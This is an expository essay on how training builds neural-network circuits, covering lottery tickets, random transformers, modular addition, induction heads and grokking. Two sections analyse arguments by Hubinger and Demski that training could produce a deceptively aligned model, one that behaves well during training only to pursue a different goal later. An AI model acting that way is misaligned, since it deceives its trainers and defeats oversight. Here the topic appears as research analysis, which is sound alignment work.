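The stronger links in the two-path example grow fivefold, but in a very wide network each weight may need to change only slightly, because the change in output is spread across many paths. Suppose 10,000 three-link paths with links of 0.2 feed the same output, half with a positive sign and half with a negative one, so that they cancel out at first. Raising each link in the positive paths and lowering each link in the negative ones by about 0.0008, or 0.4%, moves the output from 0 to 1.

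The gradients also barely change over such a short distance, so a linear approximation describes the trained network well:

*f*(*x*, *θ*₀ + Δ*θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*, *θ*₀) + Δ*θ* · ∂*f*/∂*θ*(*x*, *θ*₀)

Here *x* is the input, *θ*₀ the starting weights and Δ*θ* their total change. For each weight, the derivative on the right is a fixed function of the input, and training only sets how much of that function to add.

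John Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* uses this approximation to revise the idea of lottery tickets. He calls the set of functions within reach the parameter tangent space and proposes that these functions are the real tickets. A ticket in this sense is a combination of small weight changes that would make the whole network do the task, rather than a subnetwork that already does it. Because large networks have far more weights than they need, many combinations fit the data, and training in effect picks one of them at random.

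The picture makes precise the idea that training finds only what is nearby, but it doesn't allow for composition. One commenter objected that the functions that individual neurons compute don't change in this limit, so it can't explain how networks learn features. The commenter also reported that models of this kind usually perform only a little worse than the networks they approximate, though mostly on problems that other methods could already handle.

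Staircase targets show how large the gap between fixed and learned features can become, because methods with fixed features gain nothing from the intermediate terms. Whether a real network's features stay nearly fixed depends partly on the size of its starting weights. In the networks that Rawal and DeWeese studied, the small layers change by an amount comparable to their starting size, so a fixed set of functions no longer describes them.

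An installed part would still be useful in the tangent regime, since it would add to the functions that training can reach. But it couldn't influence which features form around it, because no new features form. The distance argument for steering therefore applies only to networks that start near useful parts and then move far enough to build on them.

### Replacing one mechanism with another

Suppose a network already recognises circles from edges, but a mechanism based on curve neurons would work better. Gradient descent follows changes that reduce the loss, so it can't switch if every route between the two mechanisms first makes the network worse. Similarly, one type of multiplier circuit adds up long rows of partial products, while another uses Karatsuba's method, which needs fewer multiplications. An engineer can't turn the first into the second by moving one wire at a time, because the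 designs in between give wrong answers.

A large network has another option, which is to run both mechanisms side by side and shift weight from one to the other. If *A* is the output of the old mechanism and *B* that of the new one, the network's output during the change is

(1 − *α*) · *A* + *α* · *B*

where *α* rises from 0 to 1. With squared loss, the loss of such a mixture is never higher than the corresponding weighted average of the two separate losses. If the old mechanism has a loss of 0.10 and the new one a loss of 0.02, an even mixture has a loss of at most 0.06. So there is no barrier, provided that the mechanisms share no weights and their outputs simply add up.

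But this reply starts with both mechanisms in place, and the new one must first form. In the two-path example, once the stronger path supplies nearly all of the output, the error vanishes and so does the gradient for the weaker path. Every combination with *a*³ + *b*³ = 1 has a loss of zero, so the network could move from one path to the other without raising the loss, but no gradient pushes it along. A mechanism that already works well may prevent its replacement in this way even where no barrier exists. A new mechanism then has to grow from the errors the old one leaves, or through noise and weight decay.

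Extra size also helps with a different kind of trap. Zhang and colleagues show that if a narrow network has a point where its gradient is zero, a wider network of the same design has matching points that compute the same function. Under mild conditions, if the narrow network can't fit the data, its best solution becomes a saddle in the wider one, where the additional units provide a way down. In deep linear networks, such points are always saddles, as earlier work proved. Still, gradient descent can take a very long time to find a way down that starts with several weak links, as in the waiting times for three or four weak layers.

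### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

If existing parts get the strongest gradients, the order in which parts appear could determine what the network learns. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger applies this reasoning to the goals of advanced AI systems. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because it expects this to let it pursue a different goal later. Its trainers can't tell it apart from a model that shares their goal by looking at its behaviour in training.

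Hubinger considered two possibilities. If path dependence is high, the model that training produces depends on how long the route to it is and how much each step improves performance. As evidence, he cited copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data but generalised differently, and reinforcement learning runs that succeeded or failed under identical settings. If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same simple solution whatever happens early on. His evidence for this included grokking, in which a network ends up learning the exact rule. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible.

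His argument for the first world begins with a model that has learned rough substitutes for the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a model learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. As training continues on more varied tasks, the model also learns about the world, including how its own training works. Eventually it knows things about what its trainers want that its substitute goals leave out, and any change that connects this knowledge to its behaviour improves its performance.

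Hubinger compares three such changes. Training could correct the substitute goals until they match the intended one, but this takes many steps with diminishing returns. It could replace them with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the trainers want, but making the pointer precise enough also takes many corrections. Or it could extend the existing goals into the distant future. If a model can already plan and its goal is to get coins far beyond the current game, its planning would lead it to do what its trainers want for now. Hubinger thinks this change takes the fewest steps, because the knowledge, the planning and the goals already exist and only the time horizon has to change.

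The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The training tasks are so varied that good performance requires a full understanding of what the trainers want.
- The intended goal is complex. For a simple one, such as predicting text, Hubinger thinks training might get the goal right early.
- The model comes to understand its training before its substitute goals have become accurate.
- The three routes he compares are representative, although he says they are not the only ones.

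His argument about a world with low path dependence rests on the claims that deceptive models are simpler to specify, which favours them, and that they need more computation to reach an answer, which counts against them. The argument doesn't rely on existing parts.

In terms of the chain rule, extending the time horizon is like strengthening one weak link in a chain whose other links already work. That would explain a fast change only if a slightly stronger link already lowers the loss. Hubinger says a pointer replaces the goals gradually, with a new circuit taking over as the old ones fade. For the deceptive route, he argues that performance improves as soon as the goals become long-term. He doesn't show that a model whose goals reach only a little further into the future would already perform better. If it wouldn't, gradient descent would face the same problem as with a lone product of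 inputs, where a partial solution doesn't lower the loss, however few weights are still missing.

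## What a network contains before training

Gradient descent changes a link fastest when the rest of its chain already works, and in a random network some chains are stronger than others by chance. The starting weights could therefore influence which circuits training builds. How much they matter depends on what random weights can contain, which might range from a slightly stronger link to a complete circuit.

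### How to find a lottery ticket

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes how they looked for a ticket:

1. Train a network to classify images.
2. Remove some of its weights by setting them permanently to zero, starting with those already closest to zero.
3. Return the remaining weights to the random values they had before training.
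4. Train this smaller network on the same task.
5. For comparison, give the same smaller network new random weights and train it again.

The network in step 4 learned faster than the one in step 5 and did better on new images. Both have the same connections, so the advantage must come from the original starting values.

In many experiments, Frankle and Carbin repeated the first three steps, removing a few more weights in each round. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, about 21% are left after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives their results for LeNet-300-100, a small network with about 266,000 weights, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. With 21.1% of its weights, the network reached higher accuracy than the full network, in fewer training steps. With 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, it performed almost as well as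 the full network.

A random network can therefore contain a small part, or ticket, that trains well by itself, but this doesn't show that ordinary training uses that part. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent finds and trains a subset of weights with good starting values. Their procedure can't show whether this is true, because it uses the fully trained network to pick the ticket. A commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* added that a ticket's weights may reach different values when it trains alone than when the whole network trains.

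In larger image networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet, the procedure was sensitive to the learning rate. Frankle and Carbin later found that they had to reset the weights to their values from 1% to 7% of the way through training, instead of to their starting values. Frankle and colleagues (2020) linked this to stability. They trained copies of a network from the same point, varying only the randomness in training (such as the order of the images), and checked whether the loss stayed low along a straight line between the copies' final weights. Pruned networks reached full accuracy only if they passed this test. Those for MNIST passed at initialisation, but those for ImageNet passed only after some training.

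For large networks, the ticket comes from a network that has already learned something. This fits the idea that training builds basic parts early and extends them later, but it is weak evidence that those parts exist in the initial random weights.

It is also unclear what makes a ticket good. According to *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Morcos and colleagues found that a ticket from one dataset and optimiser also trains well with others, so its advantage probably isn't a detector for something specific to the first dataset. The advantage could come from detectors for general features such as edges, or from weights that simply transmit signals well, like the random orthogonal matrices that Saxe and colleagues tested.

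### Masks in place of training

Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested which steps of the procedure mattered. The small network still trained well when they replaced every remaining positive weight with 1 and every remaining negative weight with −1. But the advantage disappeared when they fixed the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero. They suspected that many of these weights had been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero made some of the changes that training would have made.

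Zhou and colleagues applied masks to networks with untrained weights. A mask specifies which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Masks derived from a trained network gave an untrained one an accuracy of up to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give about 10% on either. When they trained the mask itself and left the weights untrained, accuracy rose to 95.3% and 65.4%. Ramanujan and colleagues (2019) improved the search for masks and found some that made networks with random weights about as accurate as trained ones.

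Mathematicians have since proved that such masks exist for any target network, provided the random network is large enough. Suppose the target needs a connection of weight 0.37. A single random weight is unlikely to be close to that, but 20 random weights between −1 and 1 have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. The sums of these subsets typically lie a few millionths apart near the target, so one of them almost equals 0.37. Finding such a subset is known as the subset-sum problem. Each extra random weight doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the gaps, so high precision requires few spare weights.

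Pensia and colleagues used this to prove that a random network is large enough if it is twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows as log(*dl*), where *d* is the target's width and *l* its number of layers. The depth doubles because each connection in the target becomes a bundle of two-step paths through an additional layer. An earlier proof by Malach and colleagues required a factor that grows as *d*⁴*l*². For a target with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and ignoring constants, the earlier factor is 10¹⁴ and the newer one is about 9.

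### Does a random network contain a dog detector?

In the comments on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that being able to turn a random network into a dog detector with a mask doesn't show that the network already contained a detector for training to strengthen, because the mask changes what each neuron computes. Before masking, the neurons of the supposed detector also receive signals from the rest of the network, and none of them responds to dogs. Strengthening their outputs therefore wouldn't help to recognise dogs, and gradient descent has no signal that would lead it to them.

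He illustrates this with a network that has several connections between every pair of neurons, with weights such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. A mask can produce any total weight by keeping the right connections (5, for example, is 1 + 4), so it can turn the network into any circuit with the same number of neurons. One mask makes a dog detector and another makes a spam filter, but the underlying network is the same, so everything specific to dogs comes from the mask. The subset-sum proofs work similarly, with random weights instead of powers of two. Because they hold for every possible target, they give no reason to think that random weights favour useful circuits over useless ones.

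Wentworth also makes a counting argument. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions of just ten yes-or-no inputs, a number with 309 digits, and even a huge network has far too few neurons to include most of them by chance. He therefore thinks an untrained network could contain edge detectors, which are very simple, but not dog detectors.

One commenter objected that requiring a single neuron to respond to dogs is too strict, because a weighted sum of many neurons might respond to them even if no single neuron does, and gradient descent could easily find the weights. Wentworth agreed and proposed using the tangent space instead, the set of functions that training can reach through small changes to the weights. The commenter replied that if training stays within this set and the network still learns to recognise dogs, something close to a dog detector must have been there from the start. Wentworth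 answered that the starting network only needs a weight, or a combination of weights, whose effect on the output differs between dogs and other images, and that this doesn't have to correspond to any sum of neurons within one layer.

Weighted sums are a better standard than masks because gradient descent can find them. But a weighted sum is evidence of a useful feature only if it also works on new images. If a layer has at least as many random neurons as there are training images, some weighted sum will usually reproduce any labels for those images, even arbitrary ones.

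Another commenter thought Wentworth overstated how wrong the simple picture is. The commenter argued that every weight belongs to many subnetworks, and its gradient reflects whether it contributes more to the good ones or the bad ones, so a subnetwork could gain strength before any of its neurons is a reliable detector. Wentworth found this plausible.

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives an example of such partial usefulness. An induction head needs a second head that copies information about the previous token into each position, and neither head lowers the loss without the other. But a random network may contain a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. An early induction head might be able to use that head's output, and training could then sharpen both. The essay also discusses a test from Daniel Filan, which would compare the tickets that Frankle and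 Carbin's procedure selects with those that a mask search finds in the untrained network. Finding that the two methods select nearly the same weights would strongly support the conjecture that training uses the tickets.

### Deceptive models among the tickets

Abram Demski saw a safety problem in some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because they seem to imply that deceptive circuits exist before training starts. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary of his argument, quoted in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, training discards every ticket that doesn't fit the data perfectly and picks one of the others at random. A deceptive model that performs perfectly in training is therefore as likely to be picked as an honest one. If there are more deceptive tickets than honest ones, training will probably produce a deceptive model.

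The inference depends on training being a process of selection. A comment on the same post states this assumption and contrasts training with evolution, which took a long time to build anything that pursued goals. If training instead assembles a model piece by piece, it can produce a deceptive model only if there is a path to one, and Hubinger's comparison of paths becomes the relevant argument.

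Demski's argument also requires the tickets to include working deceptive models. If a ticket is a subnetwork selected by a mask, a large random network contains deceptive circuits, along with every other circuit of that size, but these have no effect unless something applies the mask. The argument therefore relies on the tangent-space version, in which each ticket is a function that training could reach. Nobody has shown that this set contains a model that can plan and understand its own training. It may not contain one, because no new features can form in the tangent space.

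Finally, deceptive tickets must outnumber honest ones, and training must select among them without favouring either kind. The summary assumes the first condition. On the second, Wentworth's post notes that the selection doesn't weight all tickets exactly equally.

### Transformers with random middle layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested directly how much a random network can do. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The middle layers process these lists, and an unembedding layer turns the result into a prediction. Zhong and Andreas froze the attention and feed-forward layers in the middle at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. Their networks had two layers, and they tried four tasks:

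- adding two numbers modulo 199
- finding the value that belongs to a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- checking whether up to 60 parentheses are balanced

| Task | Random middle, width 1,024 | Random middle, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
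| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

Random networks solved all four tasks when they were wide and none when they were narrow. In the search task, the frozen layers showed attention patterns like induction heads. One head linked each value to its marker, and another attended from the final marker to the matching value.

Training only the unembedding means fitting a weighted sum of the random network's outputs. This didn't come close to perfect accuracy on any of the tasks. In modular addition, it fitted 47.9% of the training examples but got only 0.4% of new ones right, about the same as guessing. So a weighted sum of random features was enough to memorise many answers in this task, but not to learn the rule. The network also had to receive its inputs in a suitable form.

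The trained embeddings contribute more to some solutions than to others. For modular addition, the embeddings and unembedding contain more than 400,000 trained values, and the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Training therefore produced the representation, while the frozen layers combined the two numbers. The parentheses task has a vocabulary of four tokens. Even with frozen position embeddings, which left only 8,192 trained values, the network reached 100% accuracy, so the random layers must have contributed more to the solution than they did in modular addition.

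Zhong and Andreas conclude that training the embeddings steers the activations into a few directions in which the random layers already compute something useful. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the embeddings, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 2.8%, so the embeddings didn't isolate a small set of neurons the way a lottery ticket would.

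Networks with random middle layers did badly on tasks that need many directions in activation space. When memorising arbitrary associations, one such network learned 4.5% of them, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained network. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 predicted text only about as well as a fully trained network of width 32, although it had about 10 million trainable values and the smaller network had 0.7 million. The random networks also failed to imitate other small random transformers wider than about 12 to 16 neurons.

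*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator without any training. A kernel estimator predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving more weight to the closest ones. The prompt supplies the information that trained embeddings or a mask supply in related results.

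Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops these same mechanisms or different ones. Their experiment cannot answer this because it keeps the middle layers fixed. To see whether training uses what the network starts with, researchers need a part that they can measure in the random weights and follow until training ends.

### Which circles remain in modular addition

Modular addition provides such parts. Networks often solve it by placing the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. With a modulus *p*, the number *t* sits at the angle

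2π*kt*/*p*

where *k* is the frequency of the circle. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers sit next to each other. At frequency 2, each step is twice as large, and the numbers go around the circle twice. If *p* is 59, there are 29 different circles.

Any list of embeddings, including a random one, is a sum of components at these frequencies. Before training, the components all have roughly the same strength. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found that usually only three to five of the 29 circles remained after training, while the others shrank almost to nothing. They asked whether a frequency's initial strength predicts whether its circle will remain.

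A frequency's strength in the initial embedding predicts whether it will survive training, though not with certainty. Ding and colleagues trained networks from ten random embeddings, 50 times each, varying the other layers' starting weights and the training examples. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85, but different frequencies could survive in different runs from the same embedding.

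A correlation alone doesn't show that a frequency's initial strength affects whether it survives, so the researchers also made one frequency stronger or weaker in the starting embedding and then trained the network. A frequency much stronger than the rest survived in nearly every run, and a much weaker one rarely did. In another test, they made two frequencies strong and reduced all the others almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the other survived more often the closer its initial strength was to that of the first. Occasionally, a frequency that had started near zero grew back.

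How fast a frequency changes in the first few steps also helps to predict whether it survives. A simple classifier that used both strength and early change separated surviving from vanishing frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. But if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that all of them will vanish is correct 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the test included similar numbers of surviving and vanishing frequencies. The experiments that altered the embeddings are much stronger evidence.

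Ding and colleagues also removed frequencies before training. When they kept only the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, the network solved the task with those two and learned faster than usual. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network had difficulty learning the task and ended up with at least three circles, so training must have restored some of the removed frequencies. A network that started with only the strongest frequency ended up with four circles. The starting point matters, but training can rebuild missing parts.

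This is a fairly pure case of amplification. It avoids Wentworth's objection to masks because the gradient acts directly on the frequencies in the random embeddings, and changing one of them changes the trained network. Their presence alone is mathematically trivial, like the presence of every small circuit in a large random network. The experiment also comes close to steering, since strengthening a frequency in advance largely determines whether the network will use it. This changes which circles the networks use, but they still learned to add numbers by placing them on circles.

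### Theories of the same competition

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how one frequency can come to dominate a single neuron. Their two-layer network has no shared embedding, so each neuron has its own weight for every number. Both its input and its output weights start as mixtures of all frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let *α* be its strength in the input weights, *β* its strength in the output weights and *D* the angle by which the two are out of alignment. With small starting weights and neurons that square their input, the strengths change at the rates

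d*α*/d*t* ≈ 2*p* · *αβ* · cos *D*  and  d*β*/d*t* ≈ *p* · *α*² · cos *D*

A perfectly aligned frequency grows at full speed, one that is 60 degrees out of alignment grows at half that speed, and one that is more than 90 degrees out shrinks at first. Training also turns the input and output weights towards alignment, and does so faster when the frequency is already strong. Because each rate is a product of two strengths, a frequency with a head start extends its lead, as the stronger path does when there are three trained links.

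He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the best-aligned one is very likely to dominate. The proof assumes that neurons square their input and that the network trains on every pair of numbers. In simulations with random starting strengths, both strength and alignment mattered.

However, the network as a whole kept every frequency. With a modulus of 23, there were 11 frequencies, and each of the 512 neurons ended up with one of them. The starting weights determined which neuron handled which frequency, so individual neurons showed strong path dependence, but the network as a whole converged to the same complete set every time.

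Only a few circles remained in the networks Ding and colleagues studied, which pass every number through a shared embedding and use strong weight decay. More circles remained with less weight decay or larger embeddings. Without weight decay, all of them remained, but the network failed on new examples. So competition between frequencies across a whole network seems to depend on limits that the architecture and training settings impose.

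Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give the starting weights a smaller role. In their theory of two-layer networks with very small starting weights, all neurons are dormant at first, with almost no effect on the output. Each one slowly turns towards whatever best reduces the remaining error, until one becomes strong enough to change the output. The others then adjust to the error that is left. For modular addition, they conclude that the network learns frequencies in decreasing order of their strength in the encoding of the numbers. If the encoding is fixed and some frequencies are clearly stronger in it, the data determine the order, though the random starting weights can still affect which neuron learns each frequency.

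The optimiser also influences which neurons end up in the circuit. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons per layer to add modulo 31. Judging by their outgoing weights, nearly all the neurons in the first layer contributed about equally when a network had just fitted its training examples. By the time it could solve new examples, these weights were as concentrated as if about 154 neurons contributed equally. Sager and colleagues then repeated training from the same starting weights but rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in this layer. The network learned the same circle-based method but spread it over the equivalent of 254 neurons, and its accuracy on new examples was about two percentage points lower.

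The networks were then trained on subtraction, which can use the same circles. Those with concentrated circuits learned it about twice as fast, largely by bringing their nearly unused neurons into the circuit. Useful features from the first task and spare neurons may therefore both help a network learn the next one.

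## Watching circuits form during training

The frequencies in modular addition are easy to track during training because every random embedding contains all of them. Most parts of a language model have no such obvious counterpart in the random weights, so researchers test each checkpoint for a known component and note when it first appears. The induction circuit is the best-studied example.

### Two heads that need each other

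Suppose a text mentions "Marie Tharp" and later contains "Marie" again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together to complete such a pattern:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Tharp" now carries a record that "Marie" came before it.
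2. At the second "Marie", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with this record and copies the token it finds there, "Tharp", to the output.

In ordinary text, a previous-token head may be useful by itself, because the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. The previous-token head could therefore form first and the induction head later. But small transformers also learn the induction circuit from random tokens in which only one stretch repeats. In this data, information about the previous token helps predict the next one only if an induction head uses it, and an induction head has nothing to match without that information. If both heads had zero effect at the start, neither would receive any gradient.

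The usual answer is that a weak version of one head already exists. A random network may contain a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. If "Marie" is the tenth token, this head gives it a weight of 1/11, or 9.1%, at the eleventh position, 8.3% at the twelfth and 5% at the twentieth. Positions before the tenth contain no trace of "Marie". A later head that matches on this trace would attend slightly more to "Tharp" than to the words after it, and least to the words before "Marie". (The trace is slightly stronger, 10%, at the first "Marie" itself.) The prediction would be poor but better than chance, so both heads receive some gradient. As one head becomes more selective, the gradient for the other grows, which would explain why induction heads form abruptly after a long plateau.

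Parts form in pairs in modular addition too. A neuron's input weights for a frequency are useful only if its output weights pass that frequency on. In the equations of He and colleagues, the growth of each set of weights depends on the strength of the other.

If this answer is right, the induction circuit's formation is closer to amplification than to composition, because both heads start weak and strengthen together, and neither is finished when the other begins. But the evidence is thin, and it is hard to tell whether the weak version of the circuit was present in the random weights or arose by chance in the first few hundred steps.

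### A temporary strategy and its successor

In-context learning is the ability to solve a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Small transformers sometimes acquire this ability and later lose it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced this disappearance to particular attention heads.

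Their network had two layers of eight attention heads each. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image whose label the network had to predict. One of the first two images always came from the same class as the third. There were 12,800 classes, and each kept its label throughout training, so the network could succeed in two ways:

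- With the context strategy, it finds the matching image in the sequence and copies the label next to it.
- With the memory strategy, it has learned which label belongs to the third image, finds that label in the sequence and copies it.

Singh and colleagues told these strategies apart by swapping the two labels in test sequences. A network using the context strategy then gives the swapped label, and one using the memory strategy gives the label from training. The context strategy dominated early. Both were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the memory strategy eventually took over.

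Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. The change happens in the first layer, where heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping layers between checkpoints. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints barely changed the network's behavior, even at times when the context strategy had dominated, except early in training, before the circuits had formed. When they put the first layer from one checkpoint into later ones, the network kept the earlier checkpoint's strategy.

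This meets the definition of reuse because the second-layer heads existed before the memory strategy took over, did a similar job, and remained necessary to it. The final circuit in the two-layer network also depends on the first layer, even though a one-layer network can learn the memory strategy. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the signals that second-layer heads use to choose where to attend, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (guessing would give 50%). This dependence may be left over from the context strategy.

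The shared heads also help in the other direction. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data whose labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only the context strategy could work. Training from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. The network learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run and held them fixed.

Those weights might have helped only because they had once served the context strategy. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues took weights from a network whose training data allowed only the memory strategy. Weights from checkpoints saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still made the context strategy learnable, but earlier and later ones did not. They suspect that the later weights had become too specialised. So a part formed for one mechanism can make another much easier to learn, but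 perhaps only for a limited time.

They condensed this into a model with four lists of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The context strategy needs *a*, *b* and *c* to reach their correct values, and the memory strategy needs *d*, *b* and *c*, so *b* and *c* stand for the shared second layer. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the errors of the two strategies, the loss is

*L* = (*E*₁ + *μ*) · *E*₂ + *α* · ‖*a*‖² · ‖*d*‖²

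The last term raises the loss when both *a* and *d* are kept, which models how one set of first-layer heads can't serve two strategies at once. The list *d* is eight times as long as *a* and takes longer to learn, so the context strategy forms first. But even when *E*₁ reaches zero, the loss still contains *μ* · *E*₂, so training continues to improve the memory strategy. Eventually *d* is complete and *a* shrinks to zero. In the simulation, the memory strategy also got slightly worse when the context strategy was nearly complete, and Singh and colleagues then found the same small setback in the real network.

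If *μ* is zero, the faster strategy stays permanently. This result motivated an experiment that made the context strategy as accurate as its rival by using the identical image in the context and in the question. The context strategy then persisted, and in a 12-layer transformer it showed no sign of fading. Shared heads explain why the temporary strategy appeared at all, but the data determined which strategy remained at the end, as the convergence view predicts.

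### Heads that change their role

In large language models, some induction heads seem to become function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two types. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output. A head scores highly if this restores the correct answer.

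Yin and Steinhardt followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

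They propose two explanations. The first is that induction heads may be an early, simpler version of function-vector heads, which training then improves, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads may also perform induction, and their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve more purposes. If so, function-vector heads with no induction behaviour should matter little, but disabling them reduced accuracy substantially.

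The one-way change is weaker evidence for a stepping stone than it seems. Hardly any head has a high function-vector score before step 16,000, and the induction heads form long before then. Whichever explanation is right, a head would have had little chance to change from a function-vector head into an induction head.

It is also unclear whether the change counts as reuse. The second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' network kept doing the same thing with different input, but a Pythia head that stops doing induction may keep some useful part of the old mechanism, or training may overwrite its weights.

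In the finished models, induction heads contribute little to learning from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling them while sparing the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. But the function-vector heads may still have needed induction heads in order to form during training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training, but leave it to future work.

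### Does grokking build on memorised answers?

In grokking, the general mechanism appears long after the network has memorised its training examples, so it might be built from the memorised answers. Pope hypothesises that it is, with shallow circuits merging step by step into general ones. He argues that if a circuit answers only one example, training strengthens it only when that example comes up, and updates for other examples may damage it. If a circuit answers two examples, training strengthens it twice as often, so an attention head that stores two answers should replace two heads that store one each.

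The network could next learn partial rules, which work only for some inputs. In multiplication modulo *p*, for example, ordinary multiplication gives the right answer when the product is less than *p*, and subtracting *p* once works for products from *p* to 2*p* − 1. Pope thinks circuits for such ranges eventually combine into one that covers them all.

*Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes a related mechanism for language models. The paper argues that gradients shared between examples lead to shared, and therefore general, solutions, and that this can explain how circuits emerge. Suppose the loss is an average over 1,000 examples. If only one example affects a weight, the weight's gradient is a thousandth of that example's gradient. If 200 examples push the weight equally hard in the same direction, its gradient is 200 times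 as large. This mechanism would favour general circuits even if there were no shallow ones to merge, so evidence for shared gradients wouldn't by itself support Pope's account.

Rohin Shah had explained grokking differently. In his account, a network that memorises never becomes fully confident in its answers. Training then moves more or less at random until it finds the general rule, which can produce confident answers with much less complexity. Pope objected that in one published run, accuracy on new examples rose between about steps 30,000 and 800,000, which seems too slow for a single discovery. Shah replied that gradients are tiny once a network has memorised its examples, so even a simple switch would take a long time.

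Tom Lieberum's replication casts some doubt on Shah's argument that shallow circuits probably can't merge in modular addition because there are no useful steps between memorised answers and the true rule. When Lieberum's network had just memorised its training pairs, it already answered nearly half of the new pairs correctly. Shah pointed out that a network would score about this well if it had learned only that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*.

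Pope also doubted that Shah's learning-rate test could decide between them, because faster learning would fit either account. At first, Lieberum's runs seemed to confirm Shah's prediction, as a tenfold rate shortened the grokking stage in modular addition from about 1,700 steps to 150. Pope's own runs were inconsistent, as described earlier, and Lieberum's later ones made matters worse:

- When the network had to combine permutations of five objects, no increase helped.
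- In modular division, a fivefold rate worked very well from the beginning but destroyed the network's progress if Lieberum introduced it when grokking seemed to start.

Lieberum suspected that the first result reflected the task as a whole rather than anything special about the moment of grokking. Learning rates affect every circuit at once, so these experiments couldn't separate the two explanations.

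In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers by rotating them around circles. They then removed the finished mechanism's rotation frequencies from the outputs of earlier checkpoints. This made the answers to training examples worse, and the damage grew smoothly from well before the network could answer new examples. The general circuit was therefore already contributing while the network seemed only to memorise.

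This contradicts the idea of a random search that ends in a sudden discovery. It also doesn't support the idea that circuits for single examples merge into a general one, because the general circuit grew alongside the memorised answers and was built from frequencies that the random embedding already contained.

Training strengthens a weak general circuit even when the memorised answers already fit the data. In 2023, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that this happens because the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay then favours the general circuit over the memorising one. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with each additional example, but the general circuit does not. With invented figures, if memorising takes two units of weight per example and the general circuit takes 1,000 units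 in total, the general circuit is more efficient above 500 examples. The network still memorises first because the memorising circuit is quicker to learn.

This account predicts that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and Shah and colleagues confirmed this. In that setting, which circuit the network ends up using depends on the data rather than on which formed first. Efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because a weaker form of grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

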